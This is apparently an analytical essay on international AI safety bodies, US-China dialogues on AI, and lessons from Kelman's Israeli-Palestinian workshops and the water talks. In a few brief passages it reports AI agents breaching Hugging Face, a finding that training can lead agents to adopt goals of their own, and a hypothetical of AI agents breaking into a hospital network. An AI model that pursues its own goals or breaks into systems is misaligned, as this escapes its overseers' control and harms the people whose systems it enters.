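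The panel is more direct about who benefits from AI. It reports that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent. It defines the "AI divide" as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. The members write that wider access to computing would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". This is close to an argument against export controls, although the members do not mention them in that passage and also expect national security to limit access to the most powerful models. Elsewhere they write that "proactive investment is needed", which is hard to read as non-prescriptive.

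Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that the panel tried to be neutral but took a political position by leaving out the people who build and train these systems. He acknowledges that another passage attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The report therefore does not excuse companies altogether, but an official who copies only the definition into a law might excuse them.

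The panel had planned briefs on issues "as they arise" and named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the possible subjects. Its first brief, in September, was instead about the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". Diplomats use that phrase for the joint defense of states against attack, which is close to the military subjects the panel must avoid. The urgency of the incident was a good reason to change the order, but the change also meant that the scientists had chosen the subject and that control of advanced systems came before the needs of poorer countries.

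### Which governments took part

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside its scope | Policy recommendations, several present harms | Specific policies | Policy recommendations, military AI |
| Chinese government | Nominated an adviser | Staff of a state academy contributed | Voted for the members |
| US government | Nominated nobody | No agency among the contributors | Voted against the members |

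The United States backed the first AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. China nominated an adviser for the second report, but the United States and Russia did not. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still appear among its reviewers, but no Chinese company does.

The Singapore contributors included officials or staff of public institutes from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the European Union. Since everyone wrote as an individual, their participation is weaker evidence of official support than a vote or a nomination would be.

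Open opposition to the UN panel grew after its creation. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, but when the Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

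The American delegate called the panel and the linked talks among governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the Assembly that it should not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. This objection is about who should convene the scientists, so a promise to make no recommendations does not answer it. A panel that only describes evidence can still influence what governments regard as a problem. The panel nonetheless includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members.

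Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### Capacity-building or safety first

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others that first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings reports that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

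ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that in the written consultation beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The resolution expresses development rights in administrative language, as capacity-building that includes helping developing countries gain access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use them. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the consultation, used the language of the climate talks and asked governments to recognize "Common But Differentiated Responsibilities" in AI.

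ITU's announcement ranks the themes without giving the numbers, so the gap between them could be small. The question, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its response, let respondents choose up to four themes from a list in the resolution. If ten governments replied, and all ten chose capacity-building while nine chose safety, capacity-building would rank first even though nine of the ten wanted both.

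"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was also a single option. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson's *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026) asked for human accountability and legal liability, and for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control could choose the same option as someone who finds the idea absurd. The high score for safety may therefore hide disagreement about what safety means.

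Not every group outside government saw development as secondary. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for financing, capacity-building, and technology that does not reinforce "existing power asymmetries". Even if each of the 193 member states had replied once, governments would have supplied only about one in eight of the more than 1,500 submissions. A single ranking of all the replies would therefore have mostly reflected the priorities of respondents outside government.

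Capacity-building and safety also overlap. The UN panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Someone has to know Tigrinya to catch this error, and a developer in California or Beijing may never test for it. For an Ethiopian health ministry, the ability to test AI is a safety measure. But the word "capacity" also covers a different request, that of a ministry that wants thousands of chips to build a national AI industry.

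States wrote the list of themes, and the outcome was closer to the governments' ranking than to the other groups'. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development; divides in computing power, data and skills; human rights, including the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. Safety was one of the four plenary themes but is not a separate area of convergence. The scientists who write the AI Safety Report had made nearly the opposite choice five months earlier.

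However, the governments did not get a firm commitment. The summary calls sustained investment "essential" without saying who should pay, how much, or whether anyone must sell chips to anyone else, so Washington and Beijing could both accept that wording without doing anything new.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made capacity-building the main purpose of a new organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference says the organization will help Global South countries develop AI faster and will respect national sovereignty. The statement also calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power". This puts development rights openly on the agenda, which the AI Safety Report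 and the Singapore Consensus mostly do not do.

It is less clear whose power the organization would reduce. According to the UN panel, the United States has five times China's share of the largest clusters, but China has more than every other country combined. A member that replaced American cloud services with Chinese ones would still depend on a foreign supplier. It would depend less if it downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and ran it domestically, but it would still need chips and people to maintain the system.

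Speakers whom Brookings did not name in its report on a dialogue described the organization as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western participants and few African ones. The shortage of African participants is the more serious criticism, since the organization exists to help the Global South. Speakers also suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

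The organization responds to a complaint that did not originate with China. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where participants complained that a few companies dominate the discussion of which risks are acceptable. Speakers from Brazil, India and elsewhere in the Global South rejected the assumption that safety frameworks from the Global North would suit other countries. Many participants associated safety first with harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation, and some worried that attention to extreme risks would obscure these harms.

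This criticism fits the 2026 AI Safety Report fairly well, because bias and privacy were among the subjects it dropped. It fits the other two less well, since the Singapore Consensus has priorities on child safety and mental health, and the UN panel writes at length about neglected languages and unequal access. The critics want a larger share of the agenda, not an end to research on extreme risks, and the dispute is partly about who sets that agenda.

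### The case for a narrow scope

Defenders of these reports can reply that recommendations would make the evidence less useful. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the AI Safety Report, told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions". The UN panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work, according to Brookings.

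The rule does not stop others from drawing political conclusions. When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres drew "a single lesson" from it for governments: "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Guterres was taking a side in the dilemma about acting early or late. But he is a political official, and a government can reject his advice without rejecting the 40 scientists' findings.

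The best evidence in defense of limiting scope comes from the Brookings discussion. Participants said that the safety reports' three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking those risks. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the International AI Safety Report. Chinese officials and Californian legislators would probably have been less willing to use the same source if it had included recommendations on what to require of companies. This is a clearer case of transfer into policy than any on the public record for IDAIS, although the claim about China comes from unnamed participants.

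As far as the discussion shows, both governments mainly took from the scientific reports a way to sort risks. Each could still decide which incidents a company must report, who may see those reports, and what happens to a company that hides an incident.

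## Israeli–Palestinian workshops and the water talks

Each of the scientific bodies on AI has a rule that keeps some disputes out of its reports, whereas Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, built his meetings around disputes. From the 1970s to the late 1990s, he invited influential Israelis and Palestinians to talk privately about land, security, refugees and Jerusalem in what he called problem-solving workshops. Participants analyzed their conflict together with the help of facilitators, but did not negotiate.

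Kelman learned the method from John Burton, who had run Australia's foreign ministry before he became an academic in London. In the mid-1960s Burton brought together people close to the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, and a panel of social scientists helped them analyze the conflict then under way between their countries. Kelman sat on the panel for a later workshop on Cyprus. Burton believed that long conflicts persist because people will not bargain away basic needs such as security and identity.

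Israelis and Palestinians also held many talks about water, often among experts who treated it as a problem of hydrology and engineering. The same two parties therefore discussed both a political subject and a more technical one, so the talks on each can be compared.

### How Kelman ran a workshop

Kelman usually invited three to six people from each side for a long weekend, after meeting each group separately to explain the rules. Participants included members of parliament, party activists, newspaper editors, retired officers and scholars active in politics. He avoided people who were making or carrying out foreign policy at the time, because officials have to defend their government's position and their opponents may treat any idea they try out as an offer. From 1986 until early 1993, Israeli law also barred most contact with officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO).

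Someone with no influence could speak even more freely, but nobody at home would act on what she had learned. *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) explains that Kelman and Christopher Mitchell, another scholar of the method, expected people close to decision makers to be more conformist and less flexible than people further away. Kelman looked for participants in between, whom leaders would listen to but who did not have to speak for a ministry.

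The ground rules removed most of the usual reasons for making speeches:

- Nobody could attribute anything said in the room to a particular person, and there was no audience.
- Participants were to talk to each other, and not to their supporters at home or to the facilitators.
- They were to explain the conflict instead of assigning blame for it.
- Nobody expected them to reach an agreement.
- Both sides had an equal right to have their needs considered, however unequal their power outside.

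The agenda had a fixed order:

1. Each side described the situation and the range of opinion in its own community.
2. Each side explained the needs and fears that a settlement would have to address.
3. The group looked for solutions that would meet both sets of needs.
4. It discussed the political and psychological obstacles to those solutions.
5. It considered how each side could help the other overcome them.

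Kelman discouraged proposals until each side had understood the other's concerns. Suppose the group is discussing whether Palestinian refugees may return to homes in what is now Israel. If it starts with proposals, one side says yes, the other says no, and the discussion ends. If it starts with concerns, the Israelis may say they fear losing their Jewish majority, and the Palestinians may say they want Israel to acknowledge an injustice. These concerns are still hard to reconcile, but they leave room for ideas such as a public acknowledgment, compensation, or return for a limited number of people.

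The facilitators were social scientists, often including people with ties to one side or the other. They kept the discussion to the rules and offered concepts from research on other conflicts, but did not propose solutions or judge who was right. They also sometimes commented on how the participants were interacting. If an Israeli's remark about security infuriated a Palestinian, a facilitator might ask both to examine the exchange as an example of how their communities misread each other.

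### What the method assumes about participants

Kelman's method depends on each participant belonging to one side of the conflict. Participants have to share their side's fears well enough to explain them, and the other side has to believe that many people back home feel the same way. Kelman therefore needed participants to bring the national loyalties that Pugwash's leaders asked scientists to suspend, which makes his method harder to use with AI researchers.

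Kelman also assumed that two sides' needs can be compatible even when their demands are not, that a few days of talk can change how someone sees an enemy, and that the change will last after that person returns home. Participants go back to a society that has not been through the experience and may regard them as naive or disloyal, a problem practitioners call "re-entry".

The most serious objection concerns power. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) reports on interviews and group discussions with organizers of various unofficial Israeli–Palestinian meetings. Of 39 organizers, 35 saw psychological causes such as distrust, prejudice and dehumanization as central to the conflict. Only eight, mostly Palestinians, mentioned unequal power and the Israeli occupation. Some organizers who thought the occupation critically important still ran projects that dealt only with prejudice.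 Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that donors' preferences, organizations' specialties and the limited powers of unofficial groups explain this.

Like the development planners Li studied, a psychologist can therefore narrow a conflict to the kind of problem her methods can treat. A group of teachers could lose their prejudices against one another while the checkpoints stayed in place. Kelman's workshops were less open to this criticism because their participants discussed statehood and territory directly. But treating participants as equals for a weekend does not change who controls the land. Nadim Rouhana, who worked with Kelman, identified this asymmetry as an obstacle to getting ideas from unofficial meetings into official ones.

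### From the workshop to the negotiators

Burton expected transfer to happen on its own, because his participants were close to decision makers and he thought the solutions they found would be obvious to everyone. By the 1970s practitioners had realized that transfer was harder than he had expected. Kelman divided the task into changing participants' own views and then getting those changes to affect policy. His participants briefed politicians, wrote articles, gave speeches and talked to colleagues.

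Between 1990 and 1993 Kelman ran a "continuing workshop" in which the same people met several times. After official talks opened in 1991, several Palestinian members joined or advised their delegation, and some Israeli members took government posts after the 1992 election. Carson calls these meetings foundational to the Oslo Accords of 1993, in which Israel and the PLO agreed on a framework for Palestinian self-government. Kelman made the somewhat weaker claim that the workshops had prepared people, ideas and a more favorable political climate.

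The Oslo talks began in December 1992 as unofficial discussions that Norway hosted, and officials later took them over. The negotiators reached an agreement in 1993 partly by setting disagreements aside. The Palestinians agreed to postpone the questions of Jerusalem and Israeli settlements, and Israel recognized the PLO as the Palestinians' representative for the first time. The postponed questions were still unresolved when the two sides tried to reach a final settlement in 2000.

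Oslo inspired many imitators. Çuhadar and Dayton counted 79 unofficial initiatives between 1992 and 2004, of which 38 brought together elites or professionals to produce something that negotiators might use. The organizers chose these participants carefully, but most organizers had only vague ideas about how the participants would influence anyone afterward. Nearly half of those interviewed worried about repeatedly inviting the same people, most of whom already favored peace. Researchers seldom checked the results, according to *Tracking for peace* (de Vries and Maoz, 2013).

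### Water and Jerusalem

In *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009), Esra Çuhadar compared unofficial talks on water with those on Jerusalem. Both subjects came from the same conflict, so differences between the parties could not explain the results. She counted changes of attitude and concrete products, such as a framework for negotiation, as transfer if they moved into official policymaking. She also asked whether they affected the process of negotiation or its outcome. A workshop affects the process if, for example, an official understands the other side's terms because her adviser attended it, and affects the outcome if a clause from a workshop paper appears in a treaty.

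Water looks like a good subject for technical framing. In the early 1990s the Israel Palestine Center for Research and Information (IPCRI), a joint research organization in Jerusalem, brought together water experts from both sides to find options that would serve both. The experts knew the same hydrology. Both sides also depend on the Mountain Aquifer under the West Bank and Israel, which provides about a third of the water Israelis use and nearly all the water West Bank Palestinians receive, according to *Joint aquifer management*. One organizer told Çuhadar and Dayton that water could be "a bridge in dialogue instead of reason for conflict".

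Jerusalem is much harder for experts to treat as technical. Both peoples claim it as their capital, and its Old City contains sites sacred to Jews, Muslims and Christians.

Çuhadar did not find the clear advantage for ideas about water that would be expected if technical subjects transferred more easily. Summarizing her results and those of similar studies, Çuhadar and Dayton report that unofficial talks mostly contributed to the process of negotiation and seldom to its outcome. Having influential participants was not enough for an idea to affect the outcome. Both sides had to pass ideas and people to their own negotiators, the organizers had to stay in contact with those negotiators, and the official teams had to be willing to listen.

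The water talks show how an idea can reach officials in a weaker form. Researchers had long suggested that Israelis and Palestinians manage the aquifer jointly, because a well on one side can lower the water level on the other. In the 1995 interim agreement, the governments instead set up what *Joint aquifer management* calls a "coordinated" structure. It isn't clear how much of even this weaker version came from the unofficial meetings, since hydrologists on the official teams could have thought of it themselves.

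The route from dialogue to negotiation is easier to follow on Jerusalem. Çuhadar and Dayton describe an Israeli organization that ran a dialogue on the city's future and then lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of July 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations, but the summit ended without an agreement. There is no sign of an equal effort on the Palestinian side, and Çuhadar had identified this kind of imbalance as a barrier.

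This is modest evidence against the advice to keep unofficial dialogues technical. Unofficial ideas about Jerusalem reached the negotiators even though the subject is political, and access to the mediators seems to have mattered more than the subject. But comparing two subjects in one conflict cannot isolate the effect of technical framing, because water and Jerusalem differ in other ways. Desalination can increase the supply of fresh water, and there is no equivalent for the Old City. The mediators at Camp David may also have welcomed outside ideas on Jerusalem because officials had avoided the subject for years.

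The subject does not determine the framing either. A Canadian-led group, the Jerusalem Old City Initiative, worked out how a special administration could police and run the Old City while the two states left sovereignty aside. This was a fairly technical approach to the most political subject in the conflict. Comparing the initiative with the less technical dialogues on Jerusalem would be useful, but Carson, who studied it, found its influence hard to assess because there were hardly any official talks for it to influence.

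### The Joint Water Committee

The 1995 agreement says "Israel recognizes the Palestinian water rights in the West Bank" but leaves those rights for a final settlement. A Palestinian reader could take "water rights" to mean ownership of the water under Palestinian land, and an Israeli reader could take it to mean a reasonable supply. The negotiators knew they had not defined the rights, so they had set this disagreement aside. In the meantime, they needed rules for drilling wells and laying pipes.

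The negotiators began with the amounts each side was already using. The agreement listed Israeli use of the Mountain Aquifer as 483 million cubic meters a year and Palestinian use as 118 million, or about 80 and 20 percent. The negotiators estimated that the Palestinians would need another 70 to 80 million. Existing use is a convenient baseline because hydrologists can measure it. But Israel had controlled water in the West Bank since 1967 and had limited Palestinian drilling, so the figures partly reflected the occupation.

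IEMed (2008), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, also criticizes the method because the negotiators divided the water like a pie, although it flows from place to place and its quality changes on the way. A fixed number of cubic meters also does not account for water becoming too salty or polluted to drink.

The two sides created the Joint Water Committee to approve new projects in the West Bank. It had equal numbers of Israelis and Palestinians and decided by consensus, so each side could veto the other's projects. The arrangement was less fair than it looks, because the committee had no authority over wells inside Israel, even those that drew on the same aquifer as wells in the West Bank, and Palestinian projects in the roughly 60 percent of the West Bank under full Israeli control also needed a permit from the Israeli military administration.

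The vetoes also had unequal effects, because a side that can live with the existing arrangement loses less by rejecting changes to it. If the committee had rejected every application for ten years, Israelis would have kept about four fifths of the water from the aquifer, and the Palestinians, whose population was growing fast, would have had to share their fifth among more people.

Jan Selby, a British political scientist, made the best-known case against the arrangement. In *Dressing Up Domination as 'Co-operation'* (2003), he argued that the 1995 agreement largely formalized the system that Israel had already built and gave it a new name. The Palestinian Authority took over the work of supplying towns and villages, while Israel kept control of the main flows. For *Cooperation, Domination and Colonisation* (2013) he went through the committee's records from 1995 to 2008. These are his approximate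 rates of approval, with ranges for the Palestinian projects:

| Type of project | Palestinian applications approved | Israeli applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| Wells | 30 to 66 percent | 100 percent |
| Supply networks | 50 to 80 percent | 100 percent |

The Israeli applications were mainly for pipes and wells for settlements, which Palestinian leaders considered illegal and wanted removed. The Palestinian members formally consented to them. Selby found that Israel had made its approval of Palestinian projects depend on this consent, so a Palestinian engineer who wanted to bring water to a village might also have to sign for a settlement's reservoir.

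Approval rates alone do not prove that the refusals were political. An Israeli hydrologist could reject a new well because the aquifer could not support it, and the lower approval rate for Palestinian wells than for networks fits that explanation. But protecting the aquifer cannot easily explain the rejection of a fifth to a half of the Palestinian networks, because pipes alone do not draw extra water from the ground. In reply to Palestinian complaints, the Israeli hydrologist Haim Gvirtzman has said that many approved wells were never drilled. If so, vetoes explain only part of the shortage.

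The claim that technical framing hides conflict fits the committee better than it fits most AI dialogues, because the two sides' technical forms and votes had a political effect not stated in the procedure. An outsider who knew only that Israelis and Palestinians were jointly approving water projects would have been misled. The committee is less likely to have deceived its own members. The Palestinians knew what they were signing, and by about 2010 they had largely stopped approving settlement projects, after which the committee did not meet for years.

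*Water and the Middle East Peace Process* (2009), a study of public debate on both sides, found that Israelis were ready to accept joint management of water but Palestinians were not. For many Palestinians, "joint" may have come to mean that Israel could refuse. That would fit the finding and help explain why more technical contact did not make the idea more popular.

### What the cooperation delivered

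Defenders of the committee can reply that the alternative was less water, not equal control. Before the committee stopped meeting, Twite, who worked at IPCRI, wrote that it still functioned when other bodies set up under Oslo did not, though he acknowledged its limits. At a Wilson Center event, the political scientist Erika Weinthal said all parties had continued to cooperate over water despite high tension. She thought new water-sharing arrangements could encourage wider peacemaking.

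Even Selby's figures give the reply some support, since at least half of the Palestinian supply networks got approval, and many people presumably received water through them. During the years when the committee did not meet, Palestinian projects that needed its consent had to wait, while Israel could still supply its settlements. By refusing to take part, the Palestinians stopped approving settlement projects, but most of the harm fell on their own villages. This supports both the defenders' claim that the committee was useful and Selby's claim that it was unequal.

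Scientists also settled some questions together. At the same Wilson Center event, the geochemist Avner Vengosh presented three joint research projects that identified why water was becoming saltier in two aquifers, the Jordan River and the Gaza Strip. The shared-norms claim predicts success on questions like this. A water authority can use the findings to identify wells at risk, but not to decide which side should give up a clean well.

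Unofficial meetings also had small practical results. The Arava Institute's *Annual Cross Border Environmental Cooperation Conference* credits the institute's track II forum with an agreement between Israeli and Palestinian officials on the route of a pipeline for treated wastewater. The institute was describing its own success, but the agreement is more concrete than anything known to have come from the unofficial talks on Jerusalem, though a pipeline route is a much smaller question than who owns the aquifer.

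The weakest part of the defense is the hope that cooperation on water will spread to the rest of the conflict. Wolf, who studies shared rivers and aquifers, reports the argument that peace efforts before 1991 failed because diplomats dealt with political and resource questions separately. On that view, water experts working apart from the political talks could not have produced a lasting settlement even on water. The committee had existed for almost three decades by October 2023, but it did not protect wider contact between the two sides. Waging Nonviolence's *Track II Diplomacy* (2024) describes communication between Israelis and Palestinians as cut off after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and the war in Gaza began.

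Technology may still change what the two sides are arguing about. EcoPeace Middle East's *Water Resilience*, from an environmental group with Israeli, Palestinian and Jordanian members, points out that dividing scarce natural water created winners and losers. Now that Israel can desalinate large amounts of seawater, the group argues, Palestinians could obtain their rights to natural water without leaving Israelis with less water. This is a better use of technical expertise than calling the existing division neutral, because it could reduce what Israel would lose by making a concession. Israel would still have to decide to concede the rights, and a Palestinian town that depended on an Israeli desalination plant would have a new reason to worry about who controlled its water supply.

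*A Breakthrough at Long Last?*, by Frings and Lutz, recounts how the committee resumed work in 2017 after years of inactivity. That July, the American envoy Jason Greenblatt announced that Israel would sell the Palestinians more water, about 32 million cubic meters a year, as part of a project linking the Red Sea and the Dead Sea. When reporters asked about peace talks, he replied, "We are only taking questions about the Red-Dead (water) project," according to The Forward's *Greenblatt Trumpets New Israel Water Deal With Palestinians*.

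Fox News' *Trump envoy helps broker Israeli-Palestinian water deal* quotes the Israeli minister Tzachi Hanegbi saying that when people focus on the issues and not on history, "the common denominator is much bigger than what separates us." Mazen Ghuneim, the head of the Palestinian Water Authority, said the deal would help meet Palestinian needs but had no bearing on negotiations for a final settlement. The Palestinians were buying water, and the agreement did not settle how much of the aquifer was theirs.

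## Using conflict workshops with AI scientists

Kelman chose people who belonged to one side of a conflict and could explain its fears to the other. Organizers of dialogues between AI scientists from rival states have borrowed from his method, though it isn't obvious that it suits these scientists, who mostly meet to discuss a danger they think threatens everyone.

The 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues appears to be the first detailed attempt. They found little written about AI safety dialogues, so they drew on earlier meetings about dangerous technologies (chiefly Pugwash), two handbooks on track II diplomacy, and their own work in AI policy. They acknowledge that the handbooks are mainly about resolving violent conflict, often between groups inside one country, and that AI dialogues are different.

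Some advice from conflict workshops transfers easily to AI scientists. Peter Jones, who wrote one of the handbooks, describes a deadlock in which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other side's were orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to move first, and they made progress once he pointed this out. American and Chinese scientists could easily make the same mistake about each other's governments. Jones also suggests giving a deadlocked question to people who share a profession, such as Indian and Pakistani submariners.

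Guest and colleagues compare the atmosphere they want, which they call "collaborative truth-seeking", to that of a problem-solving workshop. Participants in Kelman's workshops analyze the causes of their own dispute, but Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask people to set aside their disagreements about the United States and China. They expect this to be worthwhile in most cases but call it "a difficult trade-off", because the questions in dispute matter too.

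Guest and colleagues also give the facilitator a larger role than Kelman, whose facilitators did not propose solutions. They suggest telling participants about measures that AI policy researchers have already worked out. Their main example is a plan to license the largest training runs, test models before release and keep track of large clusters of chips, though they warn organizers not to assume that these measures are desirable. Less than five months later, the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing called for registration of large training runs. Many researchers were proposing similar things at the time, so the resemblance doesn't show that the organizers steered the text, but steering is harder to rule out when a facilitator arrives with a plan.

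### Mediators who moved into AI

In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The talks were led by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that works on Middle East conflicts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* reported that governments already knew about the meetings when the Financial Times made them public in January 2024.

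This is a clear case of mediators moving into a new field, but it is poor evidence that the workshop method works on AI. The news reports describe who attended and the subject but give few details of how the mediators ran the sessions. According to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), the subject was the safe development of more advanced AI, so the participants seem to have discussed shared risks rather than the rivalry itself. The mediators may have contributed mainly their experience of keeping sensitive talks private.

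Another mediator, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, dealt with the rivalry more directly. The Centre, which works on armed conflicts, spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on a draft code of conduct for military systems that use AI. It wanted to find out whether people from the most technologically advanced countries could agree on any limits. The participants included academics and former officials who had worked in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law, so many of them could explain a defense ministry's concerns.

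In 2024 and 2025, the center and Tsinghua University ran four meetings between Chinese and European experts on AI and international security. The two hosts published the results in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen unofficial or semi-official talks on AI since 2023. As far as outsiders can tell, few of these closely resembled Kelman's workshops.

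### Are scientists parties to the conflict?

Kelman's participants had a personal stake in the conflict. Many AI scientists would say they have no such stake in the rivalry between the United States and China, since a system that escaped human control would endanger both countries. Critics reply that employers, funders, travel rules and nationality make scientists parties to the rivalry, at least in part.

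A good deal supports the critics. A researcher at an AI company may gain or lose money from the rules she recommends. Funders influence which dialogues take place. The Berggruen Institute, which hosted the scientists in Venice, has also helped pay for the long-running Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. A scientist who needs a visa for her next conference has reason to be careful about what she signs.

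A scientist's nationality can matter even if she would rather ignore it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) recounts that an American order of June 2026 suspended access to Anthropic's newest models by "any foreign national". The report mentions no exception for safety researchers, so a scientist's nationality could determine which systems she could study.

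Some researchers also take a side by choice. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip they made to China as researchers and policy specialists with no government role. They write that they "made the American case" on the risk of losing control of AI. Scientists are more often assumed to share an interest in this subject than in any other. Elmgren works at the institute that published the 2023 guide. They may have meant only that they explained how Americans see the problem, but a Chinese listener could reasonably have treated them as speaking for one side.

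The critics are therefore right that scientists have stakes, but that doesn't mean scientists can stand in for their countries. A Palestinian newspaper editor at one of Kelman's workshops shared a fear about land with most people at home. An engineer at an American AI company, however, may want looser export controls so that her employer can sell more, while her government wants tighter ones. Her interests may be closer to those of a Chinese engineer whose company wants to buy. Researchers who publish their models could take the same side on a rule about open-weight models, whatever their nationality.

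Before each topic, it would be useful for the facilitator to ask all participants who employs and funds them and what they would lose if the group's proposal became law. Scientists already make similar declarations when they publish in medical journals. The answers would change from topic to topic, and some would be uncomfortable. For example, a professor who never trains large models can recommend strict rules for them without losing anything himself. Seating the Americans on one side of the table and the Chinese on the other would not show these differences.

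### Speaking for a country's fears

Kelman asked each side to explain what it feared before anyone made a proposal. This part of his method fits scientists worst. A machine-learning professor in Beijing can explain why a monitoring technique fails, but he may know no more than a newspaper reader about what Chinese officials fear from American chip controls. If the facilitator asks him to speak for China, he may guess, or repeat the official position because it is the safest answer.

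People who have worked in government can do this better. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a May 2024 meeting in a series on military AI. One American participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. In earlier sessions, the group had played out a scenario in which an AI-enabled weapon killed a pilot from another country. The organizers gave the countries invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. One player had to argue that nobody had intended the attack and that the algorithm had made a mistake.

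The participants quickly saw that in a crisis nobody would believe this. According to a former American official in the group, the exercise persuaded the Chinese that general principles were not enough and the two sides needed to discuss details. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. This is only one person's account of how the other side changed its mind, and he was pleased with the change. But the exercise brought out a fear that both countries shared, without anyone having to speak for his own country.

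Scientists could do the same with a different story. Suppose Green-Land's AI agents break into a hospital network in Blue-Land, and the company that built them finds out first. Participants would have to decide whom to call, what to reveal and whether to believe the explanation. A computer scientist could play Blue-Land's health minister without claiming to know what any real minister thinks, and a former official could tell her what she got wrong.

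The same group's discussion of acceptable error rates went badly. The former official recalled that a Chinese participant, perhaps joking, proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" People at the table wanted to know who would die when the system failed, even though an error rate looks like an engineering number. A facilitator who had treated the question as purely technical would have been unprepared for the quarrel.

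### Putting the conflict on the agenda

Kelman's workshops focused on the conflict itself, whereas Guest and colleagues recommend keeping it mostly off the agenda. They worry, reasonably, that participants who spend two days arguing about chips may get nothing done on safety, and that officials may accuse these participants of conducting foreign policy without permission.

But Americans and Chinese have discussed chips at other unofficial meetings. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) comes from an October 2025 meeting in Beijing, the eighth in its series, where former officials, scholars and people from industry discussed semiconductors. They may not have agreed on much about semiconductors, but the subject evidently did not stop the series or prevent a joint text. Their expertise was in policy and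 trade, however, and computer scientists might have handled the subject less well.

Officials will bring up chips in any case. At the first government talks on AI in May 2024, Chinese envoys rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). If a safety proposal depends on resolving the dispute over chips, negotiators will raise the same complaint as soon as they see it.

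A rule about secrecy cannot replace a rule about politics either. *Topics for Track IIs*, from IAPS, the institute behind the 2023 guide, lists subjects people can discuss without leaking dangerous knowledge or revealing what their country's systems can do. One is preventing the spread of AI, perhaps through a body like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology. Scientists could discuss this without revealing any secrets, but a Chinese participant might hear it as a proposal to make the American chip controls permanent and international.

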